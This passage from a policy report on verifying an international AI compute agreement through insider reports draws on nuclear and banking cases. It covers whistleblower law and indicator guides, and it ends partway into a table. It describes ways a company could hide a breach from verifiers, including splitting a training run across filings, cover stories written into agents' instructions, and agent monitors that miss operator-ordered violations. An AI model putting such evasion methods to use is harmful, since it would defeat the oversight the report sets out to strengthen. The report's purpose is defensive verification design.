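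SCOPE's managers may have known more than the police account suggests. The police reported that the managers were unaware of the parts' purpose and that Malaysia had broken no rules, which was a convenient conclusion for Malaysia. But in 2009 the US government determined that several people, including Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban, had contributed to such efforts "with requisite knowledge" (Federal Register, 2009). The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) describes Rukiban as affiliated with SCOPE and as one of the people in charge of buying the aluminum. None of this contradicts what the police reported about the machine operators.

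Even if the staff had worked out the truth, they could have searched for a rule against their work and found none. The police said that no Malaysian law covered the parts and that Malaysia had not yet signed the stricter nuclear inspection rules then available. Employees of a chip supplier in a country outside an AI agreement could be in the same position.

### South Korea: scientists who knew what they had done

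In early 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute used lasers to produce about 0.2 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 10%. South Korea had to report such work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, but did not do so until August 2004. According to the government's explanation in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), about 14 scientists took part, only the institute's president had authorized the experiments, and the work was part of a larger project on separating other materials, such as gadolinium.

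The 14 presumably knew that they were enriching uranium, so they had the technical facts, but it is unclear what they knew about the duty to report it. They may never have heard of the duty, assumed that the institute had handled it, or kept quiet on purpose. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* says that KAERI did not tell its ministry until late June 2004, and that it seems to have thought it could conceal the experiments because the quantity was so small. That suggests deliberate concealment by someone in charge, but it doesn't establish what each of the 14 knew.

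The government's statements to inspectors remained false for years while these people knew something that contradicted them. South Korea refused IAEA requests to visit the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003. When it allowed a visit in March 2004, it did not let inspectors take samples, and it still maintained that the laser program used no nuclear material. If the government learned of the experiments only in June, the officials who said this were honestly mistaken, like the manager in the invented case, though the refusals make that a little harder to believe.

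The experiments came to light because South Korea had just ratified an additional protocol, which requires countries to declare significantly more nuclear activity than before, according to the Arms Control Association. The South Korean government said it learned of the tests while drafting its first report under the new rules, The Independent reported. Someone had to ask the institute what it had done, and the answer reached the IAEA within about two months.

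The IAEA also uncovered an older experiment. In April and May 1982, scientists at a reactor in Seoul dissolved a small assembly of irradiated fuel to study how to separate plutonium. South Korea's inventory of May 31 listed the assembly as still in the reactor. Anyone who had helped dissolve it could have spotted the error if they had seen the inventory. Inspectors found traces of plutonium in 1997, confirmed them in 2003, and received an explanation in March 2004.

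### A bank whose employees knew enough between them

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) concerned a customer, James McDonough, who made 31 large cash withdrawals in 1983 and 1984. Each time, he handed one teller between two and four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

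In the instruction that made the case famous, the trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of a reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary", because large companies routinely divide knowledge among their staff.

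The case is a weaker example of staff failing to recognize a violation than its reputation suggests. The teller saw the whole sum change hands, and it was divided mainly on paper, where the bank recorded each check as a separate item. Some employees may have believed that several checks meant several transactions, each too small to report, but at least part of the problem was that staff were unwilling to report. Some suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker who was avoiding the reporting rule. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer", though the jury acquitted that head teller and a colleague of aiding the bank's failure to report.

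Adding up employees' knowledge in court also comes too late to detect a breach, because prosecutors do it afterwards, with a subpoena. The three employees in the judge's example would have learned nothing from one another at the time. The principle could still be useful in an AI agreement, because a company could not excuse a breach by showing that it had kept its staff from sharing what they knew. The judge also told jurors to consider how hard the bank had tried to inform its employees of the law, which gives a company a reason to explain the rules to its staff.

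The court contrasted McDonough's withdrawals with an earlier case that looks more like a split training run. In that case, a customer bought nine checks on nine different days, each for no more than $10,000 and together worth $75,000. The same court had found that the bank committed no crime, because the bank did not know that the customer was splitting the money to avoid a report.

According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2147*, regulators later told banks to add up all the cash transactions they knew a person had made at their domestic branches in one business day. Nine checks on nine days would still fall outside that rule. A one-day limit would be useless in an AI agreement, because a company can spread jobs over months. The agreement would have to require companies to add up all jobs that continued work on the same model, however far apart they were.

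### Four reasons for not recognizing a breach

The cases point to four reasons, which often occur together.

| Reason | Evidence in the cases | What it could look like at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the rule | Bank staff who thought that several checks were several transactions; possibly the South Korean scientists | An engineer doesn't know that discarded synthetic data counts toward the total |
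| Ignorance of other facts | Oak Ridge operators; Malaysian factory staff | A technician doesn't know what the new chips will run |
| A plausible cover story | Malaysian factory staff | A manager says that a checkpoint came from an approved model |
| A belief that someone else is checking | Only indirect evidence, from the bank and South Korea | An engineer sees that inspectors have approved the job |

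A cover story is probably the most useful of these to a company that wants to cheat. Workers at Oak Ridge could tell that management was withholding information, so management needed censorship and dismissals to keep them from working it out. At SCOPE, Tinner needed no threats, because the staff believed they already knew what the parts were for. An AI company, which can't easily dismiss everyone who asks questions, can instead give each team an ordinary reason for its work.

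The cover story would also be hard to test, because honest companies give the same explanation. When a company says it is installing chips to serve customers, that is usually true, so a team that has heard this many times has good reason to believe it, even on the one occasion when it is false.

The evidence for the fourth reason is thin because it relies on guesses about what people thought in two cases. The bank made head tellers and branch managers responsible for reports, so an ordinary teller might have left the matter to them. In South Korea, the president's authorization might have reassured the scientists.

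An AI agreement could make this reason more common than it was in any of the four cases, because it would put real checkers in place. An engineer whose job has written approval from two governments' inspectors has a better excuse for not looking further than any teller had. Inspectors, meanwhile, may assume that the company's staff would notice if a job did not match its filing.

Reorganizations can add to the confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that a named team used to decide whether a model had reached a critical level of risk, and that OpenAI moved the work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The article acknowledges that this puts the analysis next to the engineering, as many security organizations have done. Specialists might therefore see more of the relevant facts, but an employee with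 a doubt would no longer have one obvious team to ask and might assume that another group was handling it.

### How divided is knowledge at AI companies?

OpenAI has divided its staff in a way that would make some breaches harder to recognize. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (July 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had used a system called "tenting" for its o1 model. Only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. The report is well over a year old, and the rules may have changed.

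OpenAI's reported reason was fear that Chinese competitors would steal its technology. Tinner gave much the same reason for taking the drawings, and at an AI company that reason is usually true. Employees are therefore unlikely to find secrecy suspicious, and a verifier shouldn't treat it as much evidence of a breach either.

Tenting doesn't always create partial views. One person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing." That arrangement helps a verifier because everyone inside the tent can see the whole project and could recognize a breach. The same person said that OpenAI later began giving people access only to the particular things they needed. That makes work easier, but it also replaces a small group who see the whole project with a larger group who each see only part of it.

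Other reporting suggests that a good deal of information still spreads. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes companies that began as research labs with a culture of openness, and whose best researchers are so scarce that they can criticize their employers in public. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and attacked the company's safety practices, several current colleagues endorsed the criticism. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who spoke about the widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. A company that tried to train a forbidden model might struggle to keep its own researchers from hearing about it.

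These employees were talking about what models can do and how cautiously companies behave, which many researchers can judge from their own work. Researchers might tell friends that a new model is alarmingly good at hacking, but they are less likely to mention the duller facts involved in a breach of a compute limit, such as which checkpoint the model started from. They also can't mention what the company wrote in a declaration they have never seen. Gossip is therefore more likely to reveal that a secret model exists than to show that a declared one is over the limit.

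The people with the most freedom to speak are a small part of the workforce. Curi is describing elite researchers, some of whom earn enormous sums and could find another job within days. A data center technician employed by a contractor has none of that leverage. Even researchers' freedom to speak has limits. OpenAI fired three employees in October over what it said was mishandling of sensitive information. Even if the firings were justified, an employee who wanted to compare information with another team could take them as a warning.

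Letting staff search internal records would help them recognize a breach more than open debate would. An engineer who notices an odd checkpoint can trace its history in an afternoon if every engineer can search the company's code, job records and project plans. If only project members can see those records, the engineer has to ask a colleague, who may not be allowed to answer. Two companies with equally outspoken staff could therefore differ greatly in how many employees could recognize a breach.

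People who change jobs can also combine partial views. An engineer who moves from the data team to the training team may learn both how many tokens a model was trained on and how many parameters it has, which is enough to estimate its total training computation. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and cite accounts of San Francisco's rumor mill, so people who change companies probably keep in touch with former colleagues. But someone who leaves a company loses access to its records, so they may remember that a training run seemed too large and have no way to check.

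The largest AI companies in 2026 look less closed than Oak Ridge but more closed than a typical research lab. Their researchers know the field, talk to one another and could work elsewhere. Technicians, contractors and finance staff are more like the Malaysian factory workers, in that they have ordinary tasks and believable explanations for them.

### What changes when AI agents do the work

As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people will see each step of a training run. In the earlier hypothetical, 60 observers produced one report. If agents did the work of 45 of them, only 15 would remain. At the same rates, the verifier could expect a report on only one such breach in four. To restore one report per breach, the share of observers who recognize what they saw would have to rise from one in twenty to one in five.

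Automation might improve recognition even without the verifier's help, because each remaining person may oversee more of the work. An engineer who used to run one of the six jobs in the split training run might now direct agents that run all six, and would know that each job continued training the same model. But the company chooses who remains, and it can more easily assemble the small, vetted group that Baker and colleagues worry about if it needs 15 people instead of 60.

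The agents would probably have partial views too. An agent's information about a job comes from its instructions and the files it can open, so a company could write a cover story into the instructions once and give it to every copy. Agents also don't change employers or socialize with former colleagues. An agent with access to all of a company's job records could add up the total faster than any employee, but a company that intended to cheat would have no reason to give it both the records and a way to contact the verifier.

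Agents usually leave records of what they did. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI says it has introduced "universal monitoring for risky actions and misalignment" wherever its Astra model works as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Such monitoring could preserve the details that human witnesses used to remember, such as which checkpoint a job loaded and who ordered it.

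But OpenAI designed the monitoring to catch agents that misbehave. An agent that continues training a model past a treaty limit is doing what its operator asked, so a monitor might have nothing to flag. The evidence would be in the logs, and the few people allowed to read them would need to know what to look for.

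## Deciding what staff need to know and how sure they must be

In the invented case, anyone who continued the model's training in the second building could have exposed the false declaration if they had known that the company had told the verifier those chips only served customers. They did not need to know the whole agreement. A verifier has to choose what to teach, whom to teach, and how confident an employee should be before reporting.

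### Four layers of knowledge

| What the insider knows | Example | Breaches the insider could then recognize |
|---|---|---|
| That an agreement and a reporting channel exist | A treaty limits AI training, and a certain office takes reports | Open cheating, such as an order to hide equipment from inspectors |
| The rule that touches their own work | A training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval | Breaches visible from one desk, such as a large job with no approval |
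| What the employer has declared about that work | The second building only serves customers | Omitted chips and false statements about quantity, purpose or lineage |
| How much certainty a report requires | A good reason for suspicion is enough | No new kind of breach, but more of those in which nobody can be sure alone |

An insider can use some of this knowledge without the rest. For example, a technician with a list of declared buildings can spot chips in a building that isn't on the list without knowing what FLOP means.

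The training run split into six jobs shows what each piece of knowledge adds. An engineer who knows only that an agreement exists sees that inspectors approved the job and asks nothing more. An engineer who also knows that continued training counts toward a limit might ask where the checkpoint came from, and the manager can answer that it came from an older, approved model. But if the engineer has read the company's declaration, which describes a new model with no predecessor, that answer contradicts it and gives the engineer more reason to suspect a breach. Knowing what was declared is the best defense against a cover story, which works because the company tells its staff one thing and the verifier another.

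Current law mostly requires only that a reporting channel exist. California's *SB 53* requires developers of the largest AI models to notify certain employees of their rights and responsibilities as whistleblowers. A company can post the notice at work, or send it once a year and have each employee acknowledge it. The company does not have to explain what else the law requires of it, so an employee could acknowledge the notice every year and still not know what a violation looks like.

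### Specialists who do not know the treaty

Experts do not always know the rules of their own field. In the 2000s the British academics Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando held discussion seminars with life scientists, first at British universities and later abroad. They found little sign that the participants were familiar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The treaty had been in force for about 30 years.

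The seminars were not a survey, so they give no reliable percentage. They may also underestimate how aware AI staff would be of a treaty. Few biologists have any contact with a weapons program, whereas a compute limit could determine which jobs an AI engineer may run this week. AI staff would probably hear about such an agreement from the news, but they would not learn there whether discarded synthetic data counts toward the limit.

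Parts of California's SB 53 are unclear even to lawyers, and an engineer is unlikely to understand them better. The law gives extra protection to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organization LawAI, this group could include a substantial share of a company's staff or only a few members of its safety team, and a court may have to decide.

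Better evidence about AI companies may be coming. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, designed a survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers which concerns they could raise, how they evaluate them, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish the results. But the survey is for the companies' own employees, so it will probably reveal little about data center contractors.

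### The case for training, and the evidence

Scher's catalog of 28 measures includes a program to teach researchers likely to be able to do forbidden work about the rules, the penalties and the ways to report. Scher considers this relatively cheap and cites as a precedent the insider-threat training that US contractors with security clearances must already take. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. An hour's training for 30,000 people would take about 15 working years, which is small for an international agreement.

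Scher places education ninth of twelve measures for organizations that have declared themselves, and treats it as a way to strengthen other measures, not to verify anything by itself. One of those other measures is a periodic statement, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way or planned. But five people who each see only part of the work could all sign honestly during a breach. It might be better for each to attest to something they know firsthand. For example, a technician could sign a list of the buildings where they had installed chips, which the verifier could compare with the register.

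Whether training leads to more reports is harder to establish. Beri and Baker note that the whistleblower programs of two US financial regulators started slowly, possibly because few people knew about them. They therefore recommend press releases and mandatory training, but the slow start could have had other causes.

More data is available on how fraud is detected. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, cites an older estimate that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. In 2024, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which surveys its members about cases they have investigated, reported that a similar share, 43% of 1,921 cases, came to light through a tip. It has also found that where employers train staff about fraud, a larger share of tips arrives through hotlines and other formal channels.

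That pattern does not show that training causes reporting. The survey includes only frauds that someone discovered, so it can't be used to compare how many went unnoticed at companies with and without training. Companies that train their staff are also more likely to have a hotline, competent auditors and managers who listen.

Trials would be more convincing, and some have tested training for professionals who must report suspected child abuse. Like AI company staff, these professionals have to act on incomplete signs. Walsh and colleagues reviewed 11 of the trials in 2022 for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They found some signs that training helped, but the evidence was too uncertain to establish whether it led to more reports of real cases.

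A verifier could run its own trial of staff briefings. It might brief 20 data centers chosen at random in January and 20 others in July, then compare what the two groups reported between those months. Real breaches would be too rare to compare, so the verifier would count reports of honest mistakes, such as chips accidentally left off the register. If technicians at the briefed sites reported more of these, they would probably also notice more chips left off on purpose.

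### What four employees should be able to recite

A briefing has worked if people can repeat it from memory. The examples below use the limits in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They also assume that approvals name any earlier model a job starts from, and that staff may know the relevant parts of the declaration.

| Role | What the employee should be able to recite | One fact to report |
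|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | "A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval. If my job continues from an earlier model, the approval must name it. Several small jobs on one model can break a limit together." | "The approval describes a new model, but my job started from a checkpoint." |
| Cluster administrator | "Jobs that train the same model may count together, even months apart. I don't have to calculate the FLOP. I report the chip-hours." | "Six jobs wrote to the same model folder and used 720,000 chip-hours." |
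| Data center technician | "More than 16 H100s may only run together in a declared building. Buildings 1 and 2 are declared, and no others." | "On March 3, I installed 64 H100s in building 3." |
| Compliance officer | "Our filing lists our AI chips and what they are for. I must know which record each figure came from. A colleague's assurance is not a record." | "We declared that building 2 only serves customers, and nobody could show me the job records." |

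Each fact in the last column is a date, number or document that the verifier can check, not an accusation. Each could have an innocent explanation. For example, the company might have added building 3 to the register the week before.

The administrator's sentences remove the need to prove a violation. An administrator who thought proof was necessary would probably give up on reporting for lack of the utilization figure. The compliance officer has the opposite problem from the technician, knowing everything in the declaration but almost nothing about the data center.

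Short recitations also let the verifier test the briefing before a breach occurs. Inspectors could ask 20 technicians which buildings are declared. If only five knew, the briefing would have failed, even if all 20 had signed to acknowledge it.

### One briefing for everyone or one for each role

Role-specific training need not take more staff time than a general briefing. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 400 of them in the four roles. A ten-minute briefing for everyone would take about 830 working hours, while an hour of training for the 400 would take 400. Most of the extra work is keeping the material correct as the chip register and the thresholds change. An out-of-date list of buildings would lead staff to make mistaken reports and could cause them to miss real breaches.

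People probably remember material specific to their role better, though nobody has tested this for AI rules. A technician who goes into building 2 every week has a reason to remember whether it is declared, but would have no use for a limit in FLOP and would soon forget it.

Specific training may lead people to treat everything it leaves out as unimportant. A technician who has learned to look for chips in undeclared buildings might see nothing suspicious in an order to disconnect a power sensor the day before an inspection. If the company delivers the training, it can also add exceptions. A trainer might say that building 3 is a test site and doesn't count, which would give the technician an official reason to ignore the very thing the verifier wanted reported.

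A sensible compromise is for the verifier to write a ten-minute briefing for everyone and a single page for each important role. The general briefing should ask staff to report anything they have to hide from inspectors, because that covers breaches nobody thought of in advance. Each role page should state that it is incomplete.

Contractors need the same page as employees. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. A briefing sent through the company's training system could miss them, so the verifier might also post the technician's page at the entrance to the data hall.

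### If some terms are secret

Governments might want to keep part of an agreement secret. A list of forbidden research methods, for example, would also be a list of methods that experts think might work. Scher points out that secrets about AI algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect, and a list that tens of thousands of researchers had to learn would not stay secret for long.

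Secret treaty terms would make it easier for a dishonest company to hide a breach. A manager could answer any awkward question by claiming that a confidential exemption applied and that the employee was not cleared to see it. If such exemptions existed, the employee would have no good reason to disbelieve the manager.

The verifier could get around the problem by publishing a reporting rule broader than the secret one. If the limit on training were secret, for example, staff could still be told to report any run above 10^22 FLOP that lacked written approval. Some of these runs would be lawful under exemptions unknown to staff, but the verifier would know about the exemptions and could close those cases. Staff could also still recognize false declarations, because whether a building contains AI chips, for instance, doesn't depend on the limit.

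This would make employees trust the verifier somewhat less. An employee who reports a lawful secret project will hear that the case is closed and never learn why. Doubt that anyone would act on a report was a deterrent for at least 40% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, and unexplained closures would add to that doubt. The verifier could at least tell the employee that someone had checked the facts and that the employee had been right to send them.

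### How much certainty to ask for

An employee should need far less certainty to send a report than the verifier needs to act on it. The draft rations challenge inspections, so the verifier should use them only on strong evidence. But comparing one technician's report with the chip register might take an afternoon. Even if only one report in fifty uncovered a real breach, asking staff for reports would still be worthwhile.

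Existing agencies accept worse odds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to Beri and Baker. That is roughly one award for every 530 tips, although many awards concern tips from earlier years and some useful tips earn nothing. Critics complain that the agency has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year.

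In 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activities that "might be construed" as outside the agency's legal charter, so they did not have to decide whether something was illegal. Their responses filled almost 700 pages. Scher cites the order as a precedent for leaders who want to show that compliance matters. The order worked partly because Schlesinger wanted to know about such activities, which would not be true of company leaders who had ordered the breach.

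### What the law requires of an unsure reporter

An employee may report on the slightest suspicion, but if the employer then fires them, retaliation law usually protects them only if they had good reason for the suspicion. No law yet covers breaches of an international AI agreement, so the nearest models are one state law, one federal proposal and one European directive.

SB 53 protects the employees it covers if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. California's general labor code applies the same test to every employee who reports a violation of any law. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect people who report conduct they reasonably believe to be a violation. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes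 the bill as requiring only good faith, but its text is stricter.

The bill's future is uncertain. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that senators proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It was still awaiting a vote in August.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires reporters to have reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it and fell within the directive's scope. It expressly covers reasonable suspicions, and reporters who make an honest mistake keep their protection.

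| | California | Proposed US act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, but only certain safety staff if no law was broken | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Also job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and the staff of contractors and suppliers |
| What they may report | Violations of any law; catastrophic risks | Violations of federal law; failures to respond to a serious danger; security weaknesses | Breaches of listed areas of EU law, including the AI Act |
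| Whom they may tell outside the company | Government and law enforcement agencies | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Authorities chosen by EU countries or the EU; the public in limited cases |

None of these laws sets a numerical threshold for "reasonable." Ganz and Koch explain it as what a person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. This helps people with partial views, because a court should compare a technician with other technicians, not with someone who has read every filing. Training can also strengthen a reporter's legal position. For example, if a technician has the verifier's list of declared buildings and sees chips in a building that isn't on it, any colleague would recognize that as a reason to suspect a breach.

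California's SB 53 requires the state's largest AI developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, which covered employees may use if they believe in good faith that something is wrong. But protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a higher standard that an unsure employee may not meet. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

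### Whether the law protects a fragment

A report of a true fact that doesn't prove a breach can still be legally protected, but usually only if the person reporting it believes that it points to a violation. Suppose several technicians installed chips in building 3. One saw that the building was missing from the register and reports a breach. The technician's belief is reasonable and should be protected even if the company had lawfully registered the building the day before the report. Another has only heard a rumor that the company is cheating. The directive's preamble excludes unsubstantiated rumors from protection, and Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect that the US bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

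The remaining technician suspects nothing and sends in the date and the number of chips because a poster asked for them. A verifier most wants this kind of report from someone with a partial view, but these laws are least suited to it because the technician has no belief about a violation that a court could find reasonable. The US bill might still help because it also protects people who assist an official investigation. But that protection requires a connection to information about a violation, and it is unclear whether a routine request for facts would have one.

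A treaty breach might not count as a violation either, because the US bill counts only violations of federal law. Its protection would be clearest if Congress had written the agreement's limits into a statute. Otherwise an employee would have to argue that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger." Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the employee would then have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Someone who knows only about 64 chips in a building could not prove either.

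Gitau and colleagues also find that the bill leaves out researchers at independent testing organizations who examine a company's models under a partnership. Under a limit on what models can do, those researchers might be among the few people who know that a model exceeds it.

Legal protection also depends on who receives the information. The US bill's list of people an employee may tell does not include international verifiers or foreign inspectors. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal law gives people immunity when they disclose trade secrets in confidence to government officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. An engineer who sent the same job records directly to an international body could not count on that immunity.

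Countries that join an agreement could close these gaps by protecting anyone who gives the verifier true information on a subject it has asked about, whether or not that person suspects a breach. A company could object that this would let staff hand over commercial secrets without suspecting any wrongdoing. A published list of subjects, limited to things such as chip locations and checkpoint histories, would reduce that risk.

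### Advice before reporting

An employee who cannot tell whether a fact matters could ask someone. AIWI's *Third Opinion* is a service for people at AI companies who want an expert's view without revealing anything confidential. It works as follows:

1. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify them or their company.
2. They submit it through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and receive a code for logging back in. AIWI keeps no email address, so they have to check for replies.
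3. In an anonymous call with the camera off, AIWI helps to refine the question and choose independent experts.
4. AIWI approaches the experts, who see the question only after agreeing to keep it confidential.
5. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions, which can take several weeks.
6. The employee decides what to do next. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

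AIWI's example is an invented employee called Tom, who wonders whether his company should publish its safety tests. After the call, the question becomes in what circumstances companies should publish such tests and what others have done. The answers arrive over about three weeks, and Tom uses them to argue for a change within his team. If he had still been worried, AIWI could have put him in touch with lawyers to discuss the confidential details.

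Such a service would be good at explaining the rules of an AI agreement. An engineer could ask whether training that continues from an older model counts toward a limit, and an expert could answer without knowing where the engineer worked. But the engineer could not ask whether a particular filing mentioned a particular checkpoint, because the question would identify the company and an outside expert would have no access to the filing.

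An official body, such as the advice service that Beri and Baker want a whistleblower office to include, could have that access. They propose it partly because violations of AI rules may not be obvious. The EU directive and the Dutch House for Whistleblowers are partial precedents. The directive requires member countries to provide free, independent advice on procedures and rights, and the Dutch body keeps its advisers separate from its investigators. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that people's ability to report serious risks should not depend on charity.

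Leaks are a risk. An official adviser who could look up declarations would be a target for spies, and a company could have a loyal employee ask hypothetical questions to learn what advisers considered suspicious. The body could limit the damage by explaining published rules freely but never revealing what other people had reported. If a question depended on a declaration, the body could invite the employee to make a report, which it would then compare with the declaration.

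Wrong reassurance is more serious, because an adviser who mistakes a breach for ordinary work may stop the only person who noticed it from reporting it. Suppose ten employees have each seen a sign of a real breach. Advisers correctly encourage eight, who report it, and wrongly reassure two, who don't. The service adds five reports if only three employees would have reported without advice, but loses one if nine would have. Advice is therefore most useful when staff are hesitant, as they are likely to be when each knows only a fragment.

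Advisers can also reduce the harm through their choice of words. "This does not show a breach by itself, but we would like to keep a record of it" is more accurate than "this is fine," and the record preserves the fact in case a colleague supplies the rest. Third Opinion's deletion rule protects the employee, but under it two people who each know half of the same breach could both ask for advice without anyone connecting what they said.

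An official body might not be independent. If a government had secretly approved a breach, its own advisers could reassure everyone who asked. Employees would then need someone else to ask, such as the international verifier or a charity, even if the charity could not see the filings.

Countries would also have to decide how much legal weight the advice has. If the official body told an employee that they had reasonable cause, the law could bar the employer from disputing that in court. A negative answer should not remove protection, because the employee may learn more later. People would also stop asking for advice if the answer could be used against them.

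## Writing indicators that separate a breach from ordinary work

A verifier must first decide which facts are worth asking staff for. An indicator is something an insider could observe that is more likely if there is a breach than if there isn't. An indicator guide lists indicators for staff, along with their common innocent explanations. "New chips arrived" is a poor indicator because honest companies receive chips all the time, but "New chips arrived at a building that is not on the register" is much better. Writing a guide is largely a matter of adding such details until each indicator would look odd at a company that was following the rules.

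### From a rule to a sign

A verifier could derive indicators in seven steps, shown here for the draft agreement's ban on large training runs.

1. Take one rule. No company may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
2. List the broad ways of breaking it. A company could train the model in an undeclared building, split the training into several filings, describe it as serving customers, or understate the computation.
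3. List what each way requires people to do. To split the training, someone has to save the model at the end of one job and load it at the start of the next. Someone also has to write filings that leave out the connection.
4. Find what an insider would see. The engineer who starts the second job sees which checkpoint it loads.
5. Write down the innocent explanations. The engineer might be restarting a job that crashed.
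6. Rate the indicator by how much more often it would appear in a breach than in ordinary work.
7. Test it on staff at a compliant company. Ask whether they understand it and how often they saw it in the past year.

The third step matters most, because a company can avoid any sign that its plan does not depend on. It can rename folders, move meetings and give everyone the same story, but it cannot continue training a model without loading it. Guide writers who skip this step and imagine how guilty people behave will probably list signs like late nights and nervous managers, which are also common at AI companies in the week before a product launch.

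The second step guards against a lopsided guide, since a company that read it would choose whichever way of cheating it left out.

Testing at a compliant company shows how often the sign appears when nothing is wrong. The test is likely to underestimate that rate, since companies that volunteer probably keep better records than most. It also cannot show how often the sign would appear in a breach, so the verifier could stage one. For example, a volunteer company might, with the inspectors' knowledge, file six linked jobs as six separate models and see which employees noticed. One exercise would not give a reliable percentage, but it would show whether people can see the sign from where they work.

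### How the IAEA grades its indicators

The IAEA has used a similar method since the late 1990s. Its Physical Model is an encyclopedia of the nuclear fuel cycle, the series of steps that turns uranium ore into reactor fuel or weapons material. Each step has its own volume, with chapters on the processes that can accomplish it (Reed and Feldman, *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA*, 2021). For each process, the Physical Model lists the equipment, materials and techniques it requires. IAEA staff and outside consultants then rate each item as a strong, medium or weak indicator, depending on how specific it is to that process.

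Reed and Feldman, who work at two US national laboratories, argue that items should be rated separately for their relevance to nuclear work in general, as well as for their specificity to one process. Uranium hexafluoride, for example, is used in several methods of enrichment and in other steps too, so finding it does not reveal which process a country is using, but an inspector would always want to know about it. The AI equivalent might be a large group of chips in an undeclared building, which does not show which rule the company meant to break but would always justify a question.

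The people writing the indicators would also rate how necessary each one is to a breach. A country can make centrifuge rotors from maraging steel, a very strong alloy, or from carbon fiber, so an inspector who finds no such steel has learned little about whether the country is making rotors. Similarly, a month-long job might be a sign of a large training run, but a company with enough chips could finish the same run in a day, so short jobs should not reassure staff.

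The meaning of a sign can also depend on when someone sees it. A filament winding machine can make centrifuge parts, but nobody would use one on the floor of a working enrichment plant. Reed and Feldman want to arrange the Physical Model by phase, from before a facility operates to after it closes. They say this would also help the IAEA choose its experts, because researchers who develop a process notice different things from those who operate it. An AI guide arranged this way would begin with power contracts and construction, move on to checkpoints and job records, and end with deleted logs and dismantled servers. Electricians would help write the early entries and engineers the later ones.

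IAEA analysts also use the Physical Model to check whether the scale of what they see matches what a country has declared. An electrician could make a similar comparison after installing cooling for 5,000 chips in a building where the company had declared 1,000.

The IAEA's ratings are expert judgments rather than measured frequencies. Its readers are analysts who can consult specialists, while AI company staff might spend ten minutes reading a guide, so they need fewer, plainer entries.

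The political setting may also differ. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, complains that people who apply nuclear history to AI often confuse two forms of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear program is civilian, while in arms control, rival countries check whether they are each keeping to agreed limits. The draft agreement gives the United States and China a large part in judging each other, and Panda warns against letting worst-case thinking shape verification. A government that feared the other side was secretly ahead would be tempted to treat every odd checkpoint as proof of a breach. The parties could reduce that temptation by agreeing on the ratings and the innocent explanations before anyone had a particular company in mind.

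### How the US government writes red flags for chip sellers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive technology, writes indicators for chip sellers. Their position is closer to that of AI company staff, because a seller sees one order and not the scheme behind it. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven red flags, or signs that a buyer may be evading the controls on AI chips. Some are much easier to use than others.

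| Red flag | How usable it is |
|---|---|
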